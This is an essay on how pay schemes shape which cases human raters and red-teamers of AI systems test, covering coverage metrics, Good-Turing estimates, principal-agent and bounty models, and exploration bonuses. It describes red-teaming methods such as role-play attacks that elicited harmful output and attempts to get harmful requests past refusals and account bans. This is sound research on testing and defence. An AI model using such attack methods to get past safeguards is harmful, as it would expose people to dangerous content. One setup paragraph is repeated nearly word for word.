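# Incentives that lead human raters and red-teamers to test neglected cases

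## Why paid testers miss some cases, and how coverage is measured

Companies that build AI systems pay people to test them. Raters label or judge a system's inputs or outputs, for example by deciding whether a web page contains hate speech or which of two chatbot replies is more harmful. Red-teamers try to make a system fail so that its developer can fix the failure before it does damage. The organiser, meaning whoever commissions the work, sets the tasks and the pay.

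A chatbot accepts any text as input, so testers have to choose what to try. Their choices leave neglected cases, which are inputs and failure types that get less testing than their importance warrants. Coverage is how well testing effort matches a stated target over the cases that matter. It depends on who does the testing, what instructions they get, and what they are paid for.

### Testers and their pay

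AI developers, universities, security firms and government institutes all organise red-teaming. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 works on red-teaming, 38 of them with human testers. Pay ranged from $38 for a short session at KAIST, a Korean university, to $2,000 for ten hours' work by cybersecurity professionals. The paper lists only twelve of the 38 as using money as an incentive, probably more because others didn't report pay than because their testers were volunteers.

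The simplest arrangement is an hourly wage, which pays the same for an hour on hard cases as for an hour on easy ones. Pay per item is usual on crowdwork platforms for small online tasks, such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Workers get a fixed sum for each label or conversation, so they earn more per hour on quick items than on slow ones. A performance bonus is added to a fixed fee and depends on a measured result, such as the number of confirmed failures. Competitions pay prize money only to the best entrants. A bounty is a posted price, open to outsiders, for a stated kind of finding. Software companies have long bought reports of security bugs this way.

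### Where the gaps come from

Some cases go untested because they are rare, but testers also miss common ones. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) argue in *STAR*, a Google DeepMind paper on red-teaming, that testers with open-ended instructions drift towards attacks they already know or that work easily, and that paying for easily identified harms strengthens this tendency. Testers also draw on their own experience, so a team of similar people tends to overlook similar things. Hiring more testers is expensive and may not help, since they can all exploit the same weakness. Weidinger and colleagues drew this explanation from earlier literature and did not test whether changing the pay changes which attacks people try.

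Testers often know little about what users do with a system. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of 15 red-teamers about generative AI red-teaming in general, reports that few of them drew on user research when deciding which harms to look for, and that the work often came just before a product's release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists instructions and team composition among the factors that influence which risks an exercise covers. Feffer and colleagues go further and call risk coverage a design decision rather than a discovery. In their experiment, different instructions produced different rates of successful attack, but the attacker was an AI model, so the result is only indirect evidence about human testers.

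DeepMind (2022) described paid human testing as effective but expensive, and said the expense limits both the number and the diversity of failures people find.

### An early exercise at Anthropic

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the oldest and best documented red-teaming exercises, in which the AI developer Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks on its language models from 324 crowdworkers in the United States. The models are long obsolete, but the workers' pay and behaviour are still of interest.

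Anthropic recruited 307 of the workers on Mechanical Turk and paid them between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 a conversation. They could finish at least two sets an hour and so earn at least California's minimum wage of $15. The other 17 came from the freelance platform Upwork and earned $20 an hour. All the workers were asked to make the model "behave badly". They chose their own topics, wrote a line about their plan, held a conversation of about four turns and then rated their own success from 0 to 4. Pay on Mechanical Turk did not depend on that rating or on whether anyone had tried the same attack before.

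About 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Some used templates, such as asking for an insulting term for group X that starts with letter Y, and then varied X and Y. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to pay, because workers on Mechanical Turk earn more by completing more tasks per hour. This is plausible, but the exercise had no comparison group on a different pay scheme, and the paper does not compare the hourly workers' attacks with those of the rest.

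Reviewers tagged a random sample of 1,000 attacks with up to two of 20 topics each. The most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour (such as lying or cheating) and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse were among the less common. Pay cannot fully explain that ranking. Anthropic's example topics included stereotypes about other cultures and talking like an extremist, and Anthropic told workers to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material, which would steer many people away from child abuse.

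Two gaps are more informative because topic tags would never have revealed them. The researchers saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, even though the models had been trained partly on Python code. Anthropic staff also found in informal tests that they could get harmful output by asking a model to play a malevolent character, but the dataset contained no attacks of this type. The workers' backgrounds may have contributed (66% had a college degree, compared with 33% of the US population, and none of the 115 who answered a survey was under 25), but nobody could check because the data were anonymous.

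### How rare cases defeat random checks

An organiser who distrusts testers' choices might draw inputs at random and have raters check them. For rare failures this is hopeless, and the arithmetic is short. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, a paper on paying people to find a model's errors, take the case of a classifier that screens web pages for hate speech. Suppose that 0.1% of pages are hateful and that the classifier errs on 5% of hateful pages and 5% of harmless ones. (The paper prints "95% error rate", but the sum only works with 95% accuracy.)

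The chance that a random page is both hateful and missed is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. A rater who reads 20,000 pages will see about 20 hateful ones, of which the classifier will have missed about one. It will also have wrongly flagged 5% of the other 19,980 pages, so the rater will find about 1,000 false alarms for each missed page. If the organiser paid the same bonus for every error, nearly all the money would go to false alarms.

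The figure of 20,000 pages is an average. A rater who reads that many has about a 37% chance of finding no hate speech that the classifier missed, and would have to read about 60,000 to be 95% sure of finding at least one missed page. For a variety of hate speech that makes up a tenth of the total, these page counts are ten times larger. They also grow as the classifier improves. At a 1% error rate, the average rises from 20,000 pages to 100,000. Reliable labels often require more than one rater per page, which multiplies the cost again.

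The usual shortcut is to check the inputs the model is least certain about. This finds more errors per hour of work, and Attenberg and colleagues accept that it helps improve a model. But the errors it finds are ones the model was already unsure about, and it steers raters away from the hateful pages that the classifier labels harmless with full confidence.

### Rare, under-sampled, unknown and important

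Such a confident error, which the model's own uncertainty doesn't flag, is an unknown unknown. Being an unknown unknown is separate from being rare, under-sampled or important, although people often use the term for any gap in testing and treat it as a synonym for "rare" or "important". A case is rare if it seldom occurs in real use, under-sampled if it gets a smaller share of the tests than the target assigns to it, and important if a failure would do serious harm.

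Figures from Weidinger and colleagues show that red-teamers can under-sample cases that users often report and heavily test ones that users rarely report. They sorted the Anthropic attacks into themes, together with real conversations that users of another AI system had flagged for undesired behaviour. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 954 of the 3,165 flagged conversations, about 30%, but only 20 of the 3,767 sampled attacks, so they were badly under-sampled relative to user reports. Requests for help with malicious acts accounted for only 13 flagged conversations but 797 attacks, and they are important to test even though users rarely reported them.

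Users' flags are a poor measure of harm. People flag refusals and useless answers as well as dangerous ones, and someone who asked for help with a crime and got it has little reason to flag the answer.

Neither rarity nor a classifier's misplaced confidence makes an error important. Attenberg and colleagues mention hate speech against data miners as a real but very rare kind, and few organisers would spend much of their budget on it. Suppose a classifier labels two equally vicious racist pages as harmless, one with 55% confidence and the other with 100%. The errors matter equally, but only the second is an unknown unknown, and a check of uncertain cases would catch the first. A chatbot can also give the wrong shirt number for a footballer with full confidence and harm no one.

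A case is neglected only if it has some importance and gets fewer tests than that importance warrants. Rarity and misplaced confidence help explain why such cases stay hidden.

### Ways of measuring coverage

The crudest measure of coverage is a checklist. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores a run of automated attacks by how many of six threat categories it triggers. However, a single lucky hit is enough to count a category, and further hits in that category don't raise the score.

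Evenness indices partly solve this problem. *ASPIRE* (2026), a paper on automated attacks against AI agents, uses two. The Gini-Simpson index, 1 − Σ*p*², where *p* is each category's share of the findings, is the probability that two findings drawn at random belong to different categories. Normalised entropy is −Σ*p* ln *p*, divided by the logarithm of the number of categories on the list, so 1 means a perfectly even spread.

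If 981 of 1,000 findings are insults and each of the other 19 harm types on a list has one, a checklist shows 20 out of 20 types covered, while the Gini-Simpson index is 0.04. If the findings are instead split evenly among five types, the Gini-Simpson index is a high 0.80, even though the other fifteen types have none. Normalised entropy in this second case is 0.54, which shows more clearly that most of the list is empty.

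All of these measures depend on the list of categories. In Anthropic's sample, reviewers often used the tag "Other", so even 20 topics left out a good deal. How finely the categories are divided also matters. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) divided wearable-sensor recordings of 14 physical activities by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement. As the 14 categories became 44 and then 78, the measured gap in coverage grew, although the recordings were the same.

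#### Deviation from a target

An organiser with a target distribution can measure how far the tests are from it by adding up the absolute differences between each type's share of the tests and its share of the target, then halving the sum. The result is the fraction of tests that would have to move to another type to match the target. With the users' flags as the target, the share for advice alone was almost 30 percentage points too low in the Anthropic attacks.

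Shares don't show whether there were enough tests, since even ten tests can match a target perfectly. Pal and colleagues set a minimum number of tests per type, τ, and add up the share of real use that belongs to types with fewer than τ tests. They call this total the blind-spot mass. Suppose it is 30%, and the system is right 95% of the time on well-tested types and 60% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy in use is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 84.5%, but tests drawn from the well-tested types will keep showing 95%.

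With τ set at 5, Pal and colleagues report a blind-spot mass of about 95% for both the wearable sensors and 275 hospital admissions. This figure is less informative than it seems, because they divided the sensor data into very fine types, and 275 admissions sorted by diagnosis code could hardly include five of each. Neither dataset involves red-teaming, but the definition of blind-spot mass applies there too.

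#### Distance between texts

Coverage can also be measured without a list. An embedding is a long series of numbers that a model computes for a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Distances between embeddings indicate how varied a set of attacks is, and a novelty score can reward a new attack for its distance from those already collected. Weidinger and colleagues computed embeddings for whole conversations, reduced them to two dimensions and used an algorithm to group neighbouring points into 20 clusters, which reviewers then read and named. The comparison of advice and malicious requests comes from these clusters.

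Distance in meaning is sometimes a poor proxy for difference in failure. One of the 20 clusters was labeled "Online Account Passwords/Security; Stories", which covers two subjects. The same weakness can also appear in a poem and in a tax question, even though the texts are far apart in meaning. Embeddings also describe only texts that somebody has written. The lack of advice requests among the attacks became visible because the real conversations were on the same map, and a map of the attacks alone would not have shown the gap.

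Some researchers instead measure coverage inside the model under test. *RACC* (2026) uses the model's internal representations, and its score rose steadily as sets of 100 harmful prompts spanned two, five and then ten categories of harm. Older measures, which count the artificial neurons that a test activates, could not distinguish effective safety tests from meaningless changes to the input.

#### What is still unseen

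The measures so far describe what testers have found. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, working on German ciphers in the Second World War, devised a way to estimate how much remains unfound. The number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations, estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new type. The intuition is that if many types have been seen only once, there must be many more to find.

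*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives a small example in which researchers asked a language model fifteen times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The answers had six distinct meanings, which occurred eight, two, two, one, one and one times. Three meanings occurred only once, so the estimated chance that a sixteenth answer will have a new meaning is 3/15, or 20%. The six meanings already seen therefore account for an estimated 80% of what the model would say. The estimate does not show whether the remaining 20% is one more meaning or a dozen.

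Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate how many species remain undiscovered, and Böhme (2018) applied it to software testing in *STADS*. It can also supply a stopping rule. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) treats a list of software vulnerability categories as complete once estimated coverage exceeds 95% and the number of missing categories, estimated with a related formula, is below one.

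Fifteen answers are far too few for any guarantee. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a 95% confidence bound on the estimate's error of 1/*N* + 2.42√(ln(80)/*N*), where *N* is the number of independent observations. For *N* = 15 the bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't constrain a probability at all. For *N* = 10,000 it is about five percentage points. The bound covers the worst case, and typical errors will be smaller.

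The bigger difficulty is that the formula assumes independent observations from the same fixed distribution, whereas a tester who has found something that works looks for more like it. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) examines software that tests a program with many generated inputs and adapts to its earlier discoveries. The standard estimators substantially underestimated the remaining risk in this setting, and an engineer who trusted them might stop testing when the right length was orders of magnitude longer.

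The estimate can also be too high. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an invented program in which the hundredth test run enters a new region and touches over a thousand pieces of code for the first time. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to more than 10, although a probability can't exceed 1. They correct this by counting the runs that contain a one-off instead of the one-offs themselves, which gives 3 in 100. The same correction would be needed if a red-teamer uncovered five related failures in one conversation.

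Both results come from automated software testing. With paid people, another problem is that the estimate covers only what the same testers, working in the same way for the same pay, would find next. A thousand more conversations from Anthropic's crowdworkers might well have contained no malicious code either. The estimate also depends on how a type is defined, as the insult template shows. If all its variants count as one type, they add to the number of observations, which lowers the estimate and makes coverage look excellent. If each variant counts as its own type, most types occur once, and the same low-effort attack wrongly suggests that a great many types remain unfound.

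### Even coverage or coverage weighted by risk

The obvious target for coverage is an equal share of tests for every type of harm. Weidinger and colleagues aimed for "comprehensive and even coverage" by assigning attackers their subjects. An even target requires no guesses about severity, and it protects types that nobody thought important. Its weakness is that the weighting depends on how the list is divided. If hate speech is split into ten entries by target group and fraud is left as one, hate speech gets ten times as many tests.

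The alternative is to weight each type by how often it occurs and how much harm it does. Pal and colleagues define a version of blind-spot mass along these lines, multiplying each under-tested type's share of use by a risk weight. Suppose advice accounts for 30% of use and help with crimes for 0.4%. If a failure on crime does 1,000 times as much harm as a failure on advice, crime scores 4 and advice 0.3. If it does ten times as much, crime scores 0.04 and advice still scores 0.3. Crime ranks higher only when the ratio exceeds 75, and hardly anyone can estimate such ratios to within a factor of ten. Frequency estimates are also least reliable for rare cases, which are the ones in dispute.

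Even so, risk weighting seems the better target where money is short, because an even split spends as much on hatred of data miners as on bomb-making. But tests should not be strictly proportional to risk, because after 500 near-identical insults testers learn very little from another, however harmful insults may be. Blind-spot mass accounts for this by dropping a type from the sum once it has its minimum number of tests. A sensible compromise would be to give every listed type a minimum and distribute the rest by risk. Some of the budget should also go to testers with no list, because they may find kinds of attack that no taxonomy yet contains. Ganguli and colleagues thought a mixture of assigned and free attacks might be worthwhile because the frequent "Other" tag suggested that people were already finding such attacks.

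## How pay per finding divides effort between easy and hard cases

An organiser who has chosen a target for coverage still has to get testers to work towards it. Testers want a good return on their time, and the organiser can see what they submit much more clearly than how they worked. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal hires an agent whose interests differ from the principal's and whose effort the principal can't fully observe.

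Paying testers for each confirmed failure seems a natural solution, since failures are fairly easy to verify, but it leaves unsuccessful searches unpaid. A tester who spends an afternoon on an unusual line of attack and finds nothing submits the same empty report as one who did no work. Testers paid this way will therefore work on cases where they expect to find failures.

### Several tasks, only some of them measured

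Most early models of the problem gave the worker a single task, so the only question was how hard he would work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave him several tasks that compete for his attention. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would focus on the basic skills the tests measure and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In AI testing, the count of confirmed failures is like the test score, and patient searching in unpromising places is like the teaching that the tests don't measure.

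In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, at a personal cost *C*. His effort brings the employer a benefit *B*, which the employer may be unable to observe. Measured performance, *x*, is his effort on the measured task plus random noise. The wage is *β* + *αx*, where *β* is a fixed sum and *α* the rate of pay for measured performance. The worker dislikes risk, but the employer is indifferent to it. The best contract maximises their joint surplus, *B* − *C* − ½*rα*²*σ*², where *r* is the worker's aversion to risk and *σ*² is the variance of the noise. The last term is the cost of making the worker's income depend partly on luck.

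Suppose the employer can measure the first task but not the second, and the worker does some of the second anyway, out of interest or conscience. The best rate of pay for the measured task is then

*α* = (*B*₁ − *kB*₂) / (1 + *rσ*²*s*)

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, *k* is the amount of unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work, and *s* is how steeply the worker's cost of measured work rises. Noise and risk aversion increase the denominator and so lower the rate, as in the older models. The new term is *kB*₂, the value of the work that the bonus displaces.

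Suppose an hour spent collecting easily counted failures is worth $40 and an hour of unmeasured exploration is worth $60. If each extra hour of collecting takes half an hour away from exploring, the formula's numerator is 40 − 30 = 10, so the right rate is at most $10 an hour, even though the work is worth $40. If it takes away 40 minutes, the right rate is zero. If it takes away more, the formula gives a negative rate, which is a fine for each failure found. Testers would avoid the fine by not reporting their findings, so the practical choice is to pay no bonus.

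*k* can also be negative. A tester who learns a model's quirks while collecting easy failures may then need less effort to find hard ones, which is a reason to pay more for the easy ones.

#### When flat pay is better

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be the best linear contract even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. They assume that the worker has a single stock of attention he can move freely between tasks, that the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task, and that people enjoy work up to a point and will do that much without a bonus. Even the smallest bonus then leads the worker to move all his attention to the measured task, which makes the job worthless. On a fixed wage, he works until it stops being pleasant, and because he doesn't care how he divides that time, he is willing to divide it as instructed.

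The main attraction of hourly pay for coverage is that testers are willing to spend the day on a hard case if the organiser asks. Most of Anthropic's crowdworkers were in effect paid for volume, and their use of templates is what one would expect from the model.

The theorem's assumptions only partly fit testing. A salaried security researcher may well explore out of curiosity, but it is less safe to assume that an anonymous worker who needs the money will. An exercise that finds only insults still has some value, so the unmeasured work is valuable but not essential. Organisers can often verify hard findings as well as easy ones, but they can't verify a search that found nothing.

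The paper's supporting evidence comes from other kinds of work. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff instead of using independent representatives was how hard it was to measure individual sales. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no incentive pay. Both patterns suggest that firms weaken incentives when important work is hard to measure, but they are weak evidence about how testers behave.

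An organiser who can't reward exploration directly can make it relatively more attractive by paying less for easy findings, or can assign the two kinds of work to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider two identical workers, many small tasks and an employer who can group the tasks in any way. If one worker is to put in more effort than the other, he should get all the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and his colleague should get the rest, with weak ones. In AI testing, one group would earn bonuses for countable failures and another would earn a salary for exploration. This works only if the tasks can be separated, and carefulness is hard to separate because each tester needs it in their own work.

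### One tester and two areas

Pay per finding can steer effort when findings in both areas can be verified. For example, a tester has 100 hours to divide between a familiar area and a neglected one. In *e* hours, she makes 3√*e* findings in the familiar area or √*e* in the neglected one. The square root represents diminishing returns, since doubling the findings takes four times the hours.

If every finding pays the same, she shifts hours until an extra hour would produce as many findings in one area as in the other. With *e*₁ hours in the familiar area and *e*₂ in the neglected one, this means 3/(2√*e*₁) = 1/(2√*e*₂), so √*e*₁ = 3√*e*₂ and *e*₁ = 9*e*₂. She spends 90 hours in the familiar area and 10 in the neglected one, a ninefold difference, although the same number of hours would produce only three times as many findings in the familiar area.

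If a neglected finding instead earns *m* times as much as a familiar one, the ratio of familiar to neglected hours is (3/*m*)². An even split therefore requires triple pay for neglected findings (*m* = 3), which reduces total findings from 31.6 to 28.3.

Suppose a neglected finding is worth *v* times as much as a familiar one and pays *m* times as much. An organiser who could direct the tester's hours would divide them in the ratio (3/*v*)², but the tester divides them in the ratio (3/*m*)². These are equal when *m* = *v*, so a neglected finding should pay *v* times as much as a familiar one.

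| Pay and value of a neglected finding, relative to a familiar one | Hours in familiar area | Hours in neglected area | Familiar findings | Neglected findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 28.5 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 69 | 31 | 25.0 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 26 | 74 | 15.4 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 8 | 92 | 8.6 | 9.6 |

If findings in both areas are worth the same, 90 hours to 10 is the right division, and the second area isn't neglected. Its difficulty, three times that of the first, doesn't justify triple pay. But if its findings are worth ten times as much, it remains badly under-tested even with triple pay and an even split of hours.

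The rule that prices should follow values holds for any pattern of diminishing returns, not just square roots, as long as the tester's total hours don't change. It also assumes that every finding in an area is worth the same, which is doubtful when the five-hundredth insult adds so little information. The tester must know how productive she would be in each area, and someone who has never tried the neglected one is likely to guess. Finally, the rule assumes that she works alone, so nobody else can report the same failure first.

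### Ten testers and the first-finder rule

Many organisers pay only for the first valid report of a failure, because a second report is of little use to them. This rule makes each tester's income depend on which cases the others test.

Suppose ten testers choose between a promising area, which contains a failure with probability 0.8, and a neglected one, which contains a failure with probability 0.2. The two failures would be equally serious. If an area contains a failure, each tester who searches there has a 0.3 chance of finding the failure, independently of the others, and the first to report it wins a prize.

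Suppose ten testers choose between a promising area, which has a 0.8 chance of containing a failure, and a neglected area, which has a 0.2 chance. Each tester has a 0.3 chance of finding a failure if it is there, and only the first to find it wins a prize. With *n* testers in the promising area, the chance that at least one of them finds a failure is 0.8 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ), or 0.777 if all ten search there. Each is equally likely to be first, so each expects 0.078 prizes. A tester who moved alone to the neglected area would expect 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 prizes, so nobody moves. However, the testers would find the most failures with seven in the promising area and three in the neglected one, averaging 0.7341 + 0.1314 = 0.8655.

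All ten testers choose the same area because their pay depends little on how many additional failures they help find. The tenth tester raises the expected number of failures found by only 0.01 but expects to earn 0.078, nearly eight times as much, mostly by winning prizes that one of the other nine would otherwise have won. In the neglected area, she would have raised the expected number by 0.06.

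A larger prize for the neglected area can correct this. The split of seven testers in the promising area and three in the neglected area lasts only if no tester would gain by switching. Each of the seven expects 0.734/7 = 0.105 prizes. She would expect 0.038 times the multiplier on the neglected area's prize if she became the fourth tester there, so she stays if the multiplier is below about 2.76. Each of the three expects 0.0438 times the multiplier and would expect 0.0942 prizes as the eighth tester in the promising area, so she stays if the multiplier is above about 2.15.

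| Prize in the neglected area, relative to the promising one | Testers in promising area | Testers in neglected area | Expected failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.30 | 10 | 0 | 0.777 |
| 1.30 to 1.67 | 9 | 1 | 0.828 |
| 1.67 to 2.15 | 8 | 2 | 0.856 |
| 2.15 to 2.76 | 7 | 3 | 0.866 |
| 2.76 to 3.54 | 6 | 4 | 0.858 |
| 3.54 to 4.53 | 5 | 5 | 0.832 |

An organiser can therefore set the multiplier fairly far from the ideal and lose few findings. Even with the multiplier that splits testers equally, they find more than they would with equal prizes. The division of testers depends only on the ratio of the prizes, so the organiser could also cut the prize in the promising area, as long as enough testers still take part.

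The lone tester's prices had to match the value of her findings. Here, the prizes have to differ even though the two failures are equally valuable. The extra pay offsets the first-finder rule, which rewards people too much for searching where many others are already searching.

All this assumes that the testers have equal skill, choose once and know the probabilities. It also leaves out attackers searching for the same failures, whom some models of bounties include. In a real programme, testers could change areas after the first report, which would remove some of the waste. The probabilities are a harder problem, because too few people have tested a neglected area for anyone to have good grounds for saying that it contains a failure with probability 0.2.

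#### The same problem among scientists

Scientists who compete for credit face much the same choice. In *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, Kleinberg and Oren asked how credit affects which problems a research community works on. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver restate that paper's basic model in a 2018 student project report, *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*. Each researcher picks the one project that maximises their expected credit. Each project has a known importance, and each researcher has a known chance of solving it, independent of everyone else's. Those who succeed share the credit equally. The ten testers are a special case of this model, with importances of 0.8 and 0.2 and a 0.3 chance of success, because an equal chance of being first is worth as much on average as an equal share of the prize.

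Kleinberg and Oren proved that selfish choices achieve at least half of the best possible total importance at any Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by switching alone. For ten identical researchers, the best total can be up to 1.9 times what they achieve. The testers above lose about 10%, much less than in this worst case.

A community can also change the credit that a problem carries, just as the organiser changed the prizes. The main finding of *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012) is that communities may have to over-reward their key challenges, giving them more credit than their importance alone would justify, to make sure that someone solves them. Some central body must work out the right credits, however, and Carmon and colleagues point out that even finding the best allocation of researchers is computationally intractable in general. Finding it takes a minute with two areas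 and ten identical testers, but a real programme has hundreds of failure types and testers with different skills.

#### Other ways to pay for duplicates

Paying every finder in full removes the one thing that discourages testers from crowding into the same area, though it might seem fairer than paying only the first. A tester in the example would expect 0.24 prizes in the promising area and 0.06 in the neglected one, however many others were there. If the multiplier on the neglected area's prize were below 4, all ten testers would choose the promising area. If it were above 4, all ten would switch, and the expected number of failures found would drop to 0.194. Carmon and colleagues give an extreme case with as many projects as researchers, where everyone is certain to succeed and one project is very slightly more important than the rest. If everyone who succeeds gets full credit, all the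 researchers choose that project and leave the others undone. Cutting the credit to 90% when several people succeed doesn't solve the problem.

The opposite extreme is to pay only if exactly one tester reports the failure. A tester then wins a prize only when nobody else would have found the failure, so her expected pay equals what she adds. In the example, equal prizes now produce the split of seven and three. *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (2018) proves a similar result for players who choose between sites of different value. Among rules that base the reward on how many players pick a site, only rewarding a player who is alone there gives the best coverage whatever the sites are worth. Fining players who pick the same site increases competition but reduces coverage.

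Testers would probably hate such a rule. Two people who had each found the same dangerous failure would get nothing, and a malicious rival could cancel someone's prize by copying the report. The expected number of prizes also falls from 0.87 to 0.29, so the organiser would have to roughly triple the size of each prize to keep incomes level. A gentler rule that shares rewards according to contribution may do nearly as well. Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović (2016) studied sites such as online question-and-answer forums, where people choose which projects to contribute to. They found that the total value comes close to the maximum if each project rewards its contributors approximately in proportion to what they add, even when people are unsure of one another's abilities.

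Testers may also crowd together less than a model based only on money predicts. Carmon and colleagues added a penalty to their model for the disappointment of being beaten to a result. For identical researchers, the penalty lowered the worst-case ratio from 2 to below 1.5, and in simulations with 50 researchers and 100 projects it brought their choices close to the best allocation. Testers who dislike losing a week's work to a duplicate may likewise spread out more, and would then need a smaller multiplier.

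### Paying people to explore

In the examples so far, everyone knows how likely each area is to contain a failure. In a neglected area, the first few attempts matter partly because they show whether more are worthwhile. That information benefits the organiser and later testers, but the person who makes the attempt bears the risk of finding nothing. Steele (2015), in *Incentives encourage greater exploration, research finds*, describes crowdworkers who may spend all their time on familiar tasks with small but reliable rewards, and birdwatchers who go where sightings are certain, a problem that the bird-recording project eBird has faced.

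Peter Frazier, David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Robert Kleinberg analysed this problem in 2014 as a multi-armed bandit, a standard model in which a player faces many slot machines with unknown payouts. She must divide her plays between machines that have paid well so far and those she knows little about. In their version, people arrive one at a time, see all earlier results, and play the machine with the highest expected payout for themselves. Each person plays only once, so none has a reason to gather information for later players. An organiser, who doesn't play, can offer them a bonus for choosing a particular machine. If an hour in a familiar area brings a tester $20 on average and an hour in an unexplored one brings $12, the bonus for exploring must be at least $8.

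Kempe (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration*, states exactly how much such bonuses can achieve. Let *b* be the organiser's total payments and *ρ* the total reward from all plays, both as fractions of what an organiser who controlled every choice could earn. Let *γ* be the discount factor, so that with *γ* = 0.9 a reward in the next round counts for 90% of the same reward now. The organiser can guarantee *ρ* in every possible case if and only if

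√*b* + √(1 − *ρ*) ≥ √*γ*

With *γ* = 0.9 and no bonuses, the guarantee is only 10% of the ideal reward. Bonuses worth 10% of the ideal reward raise it to 60%, and bonuses worth 20% raise it to about 75%. A guarantee of 100% would require bonuses worth 90%. The first bonuses for exploration therefore raise the guarantee by far the most. These figures are for the least favourable case, and an organiser will usually do better.

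The organiser can achieve the guarantee with a simple policy, without paying for exploration in every round. In each round, the organiser lets the tester choose freely with a fixed probability and otherwise pays her to make the choice that is best in the long run.

In *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money*, Han, Kempe and Qiang (2015) drop the assumption that everyone values money equally. A bonus that tempts a student may not tempt a well-paid engineer, and some people won't respond to money at all. The organiser's guarantee improves, or at least gets no worse, with better information about how much each person cares about money. They still assume that each person comes only once, and note that someone who returned might choose so as to influence what the organiser learns and thereby what it pays later. Professional red-teamers do return, and one who profits from a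 bonus on an unexplored area has some reason not to explore it fully.

#### Why the bonus must depend on where people look

Han and colleagues also show that exploration bonuses can fail completely if they depend only on the result. In a version of their example with numbers filled in, one familiar machine pays out 1.01% of the time and another 0.99%. There are also endless untried machines, of which 1% pay out on every play and the rest never do. An organiser thinking ahead would try new machines until one paid, then keep using it. But an untried machine has a 1% chance of paying on the first play, which is between the chances for the two familiar machines.

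The organiser can add a bonus of any size when a machine pays out and another when it doesn't. If the player then earns more in total from a payout than from a failure, the machine that pays out 1.01% of the time is more attractive than an untried one. If the player earns more from a failure, the 0.99% machine is more attractive than the untried one. No pair of bonuses makes the untried machine the best choice. A larger reward for success makes all the machines more attractive without favouring the untried ones.

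A transcript of an AI test shows what the tester tried as well as whether it worked, so the organiser can pay extra for serious attempts that found nothing. The organiser can also pay extra for findings in a chosen area. However, someone has to decide what counts as a serious attempt, or testers will collect the bonus for half-hearted ones. A bonus tied to an area also doesn't encourage testers to look for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.

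Economists have studied ways to encourage exploration without paying for it. *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (2020) considers an algorithm that has more information than the participants and recommends what each should try. People may follow a recommendation to explore because it could reflect favorable results they haven't seen. In red-teaming, this would mean withholding some of the testers' results from one another, which conflicts with the practice of learning from colleagues' attacks.

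### When the organiser would rather not know

Every model above assumes an organiser who wants to find failures. A developer about to release a product also has reasons not to find them, because a serious failure found in testing can delay the launch, while one that nobody finds may never come to light. Still, a failure that surfaces after release can cost the developer more than a delay. The developer's costs and benefits also differ from the public's. If a neglected failure does the public ten times as much harm as a familiar one but costs the developer the same amount, the developer will prefer to pay testers equally for both. The lone tester in the first table then spends 10 hours on the neglected area instead of 92.

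The developer's staff can share this interest. Suppose an employee would earn a $5,000 bonus for reporting a serious failure but holds $200,000 in company shares, which she expects to fall 3% if the launch is delayed. If her report delayed the launch, she would expect to lose $1,000 overall.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm, and who relies on safeguards such as trained refusals, filters and account bans. Red-teamers try to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer uses the time they need to estimate how far the safeguards would deter real criminals. If the red-teamers don't try hard, the safeguards look better than they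 are. The argument therefore includes the claim that the red-teamers are more competent on average than novice criminals, have competitive resources and are well incentivised.

The developer pays large sums for successfully evading safeguards. Contractors receive a flat wage plus a bonus for maximising the measured risk, while outsiders in a bounty programme are paid only for requests they succeed with. The attacks must match the threat, so red-teamers are rewarded for avoiding account bans as well as for getting an answer. They should not own shares in the company or stand to gain substantially from the release. To counter boredom, the developer drops contractors who do much worse than the others.

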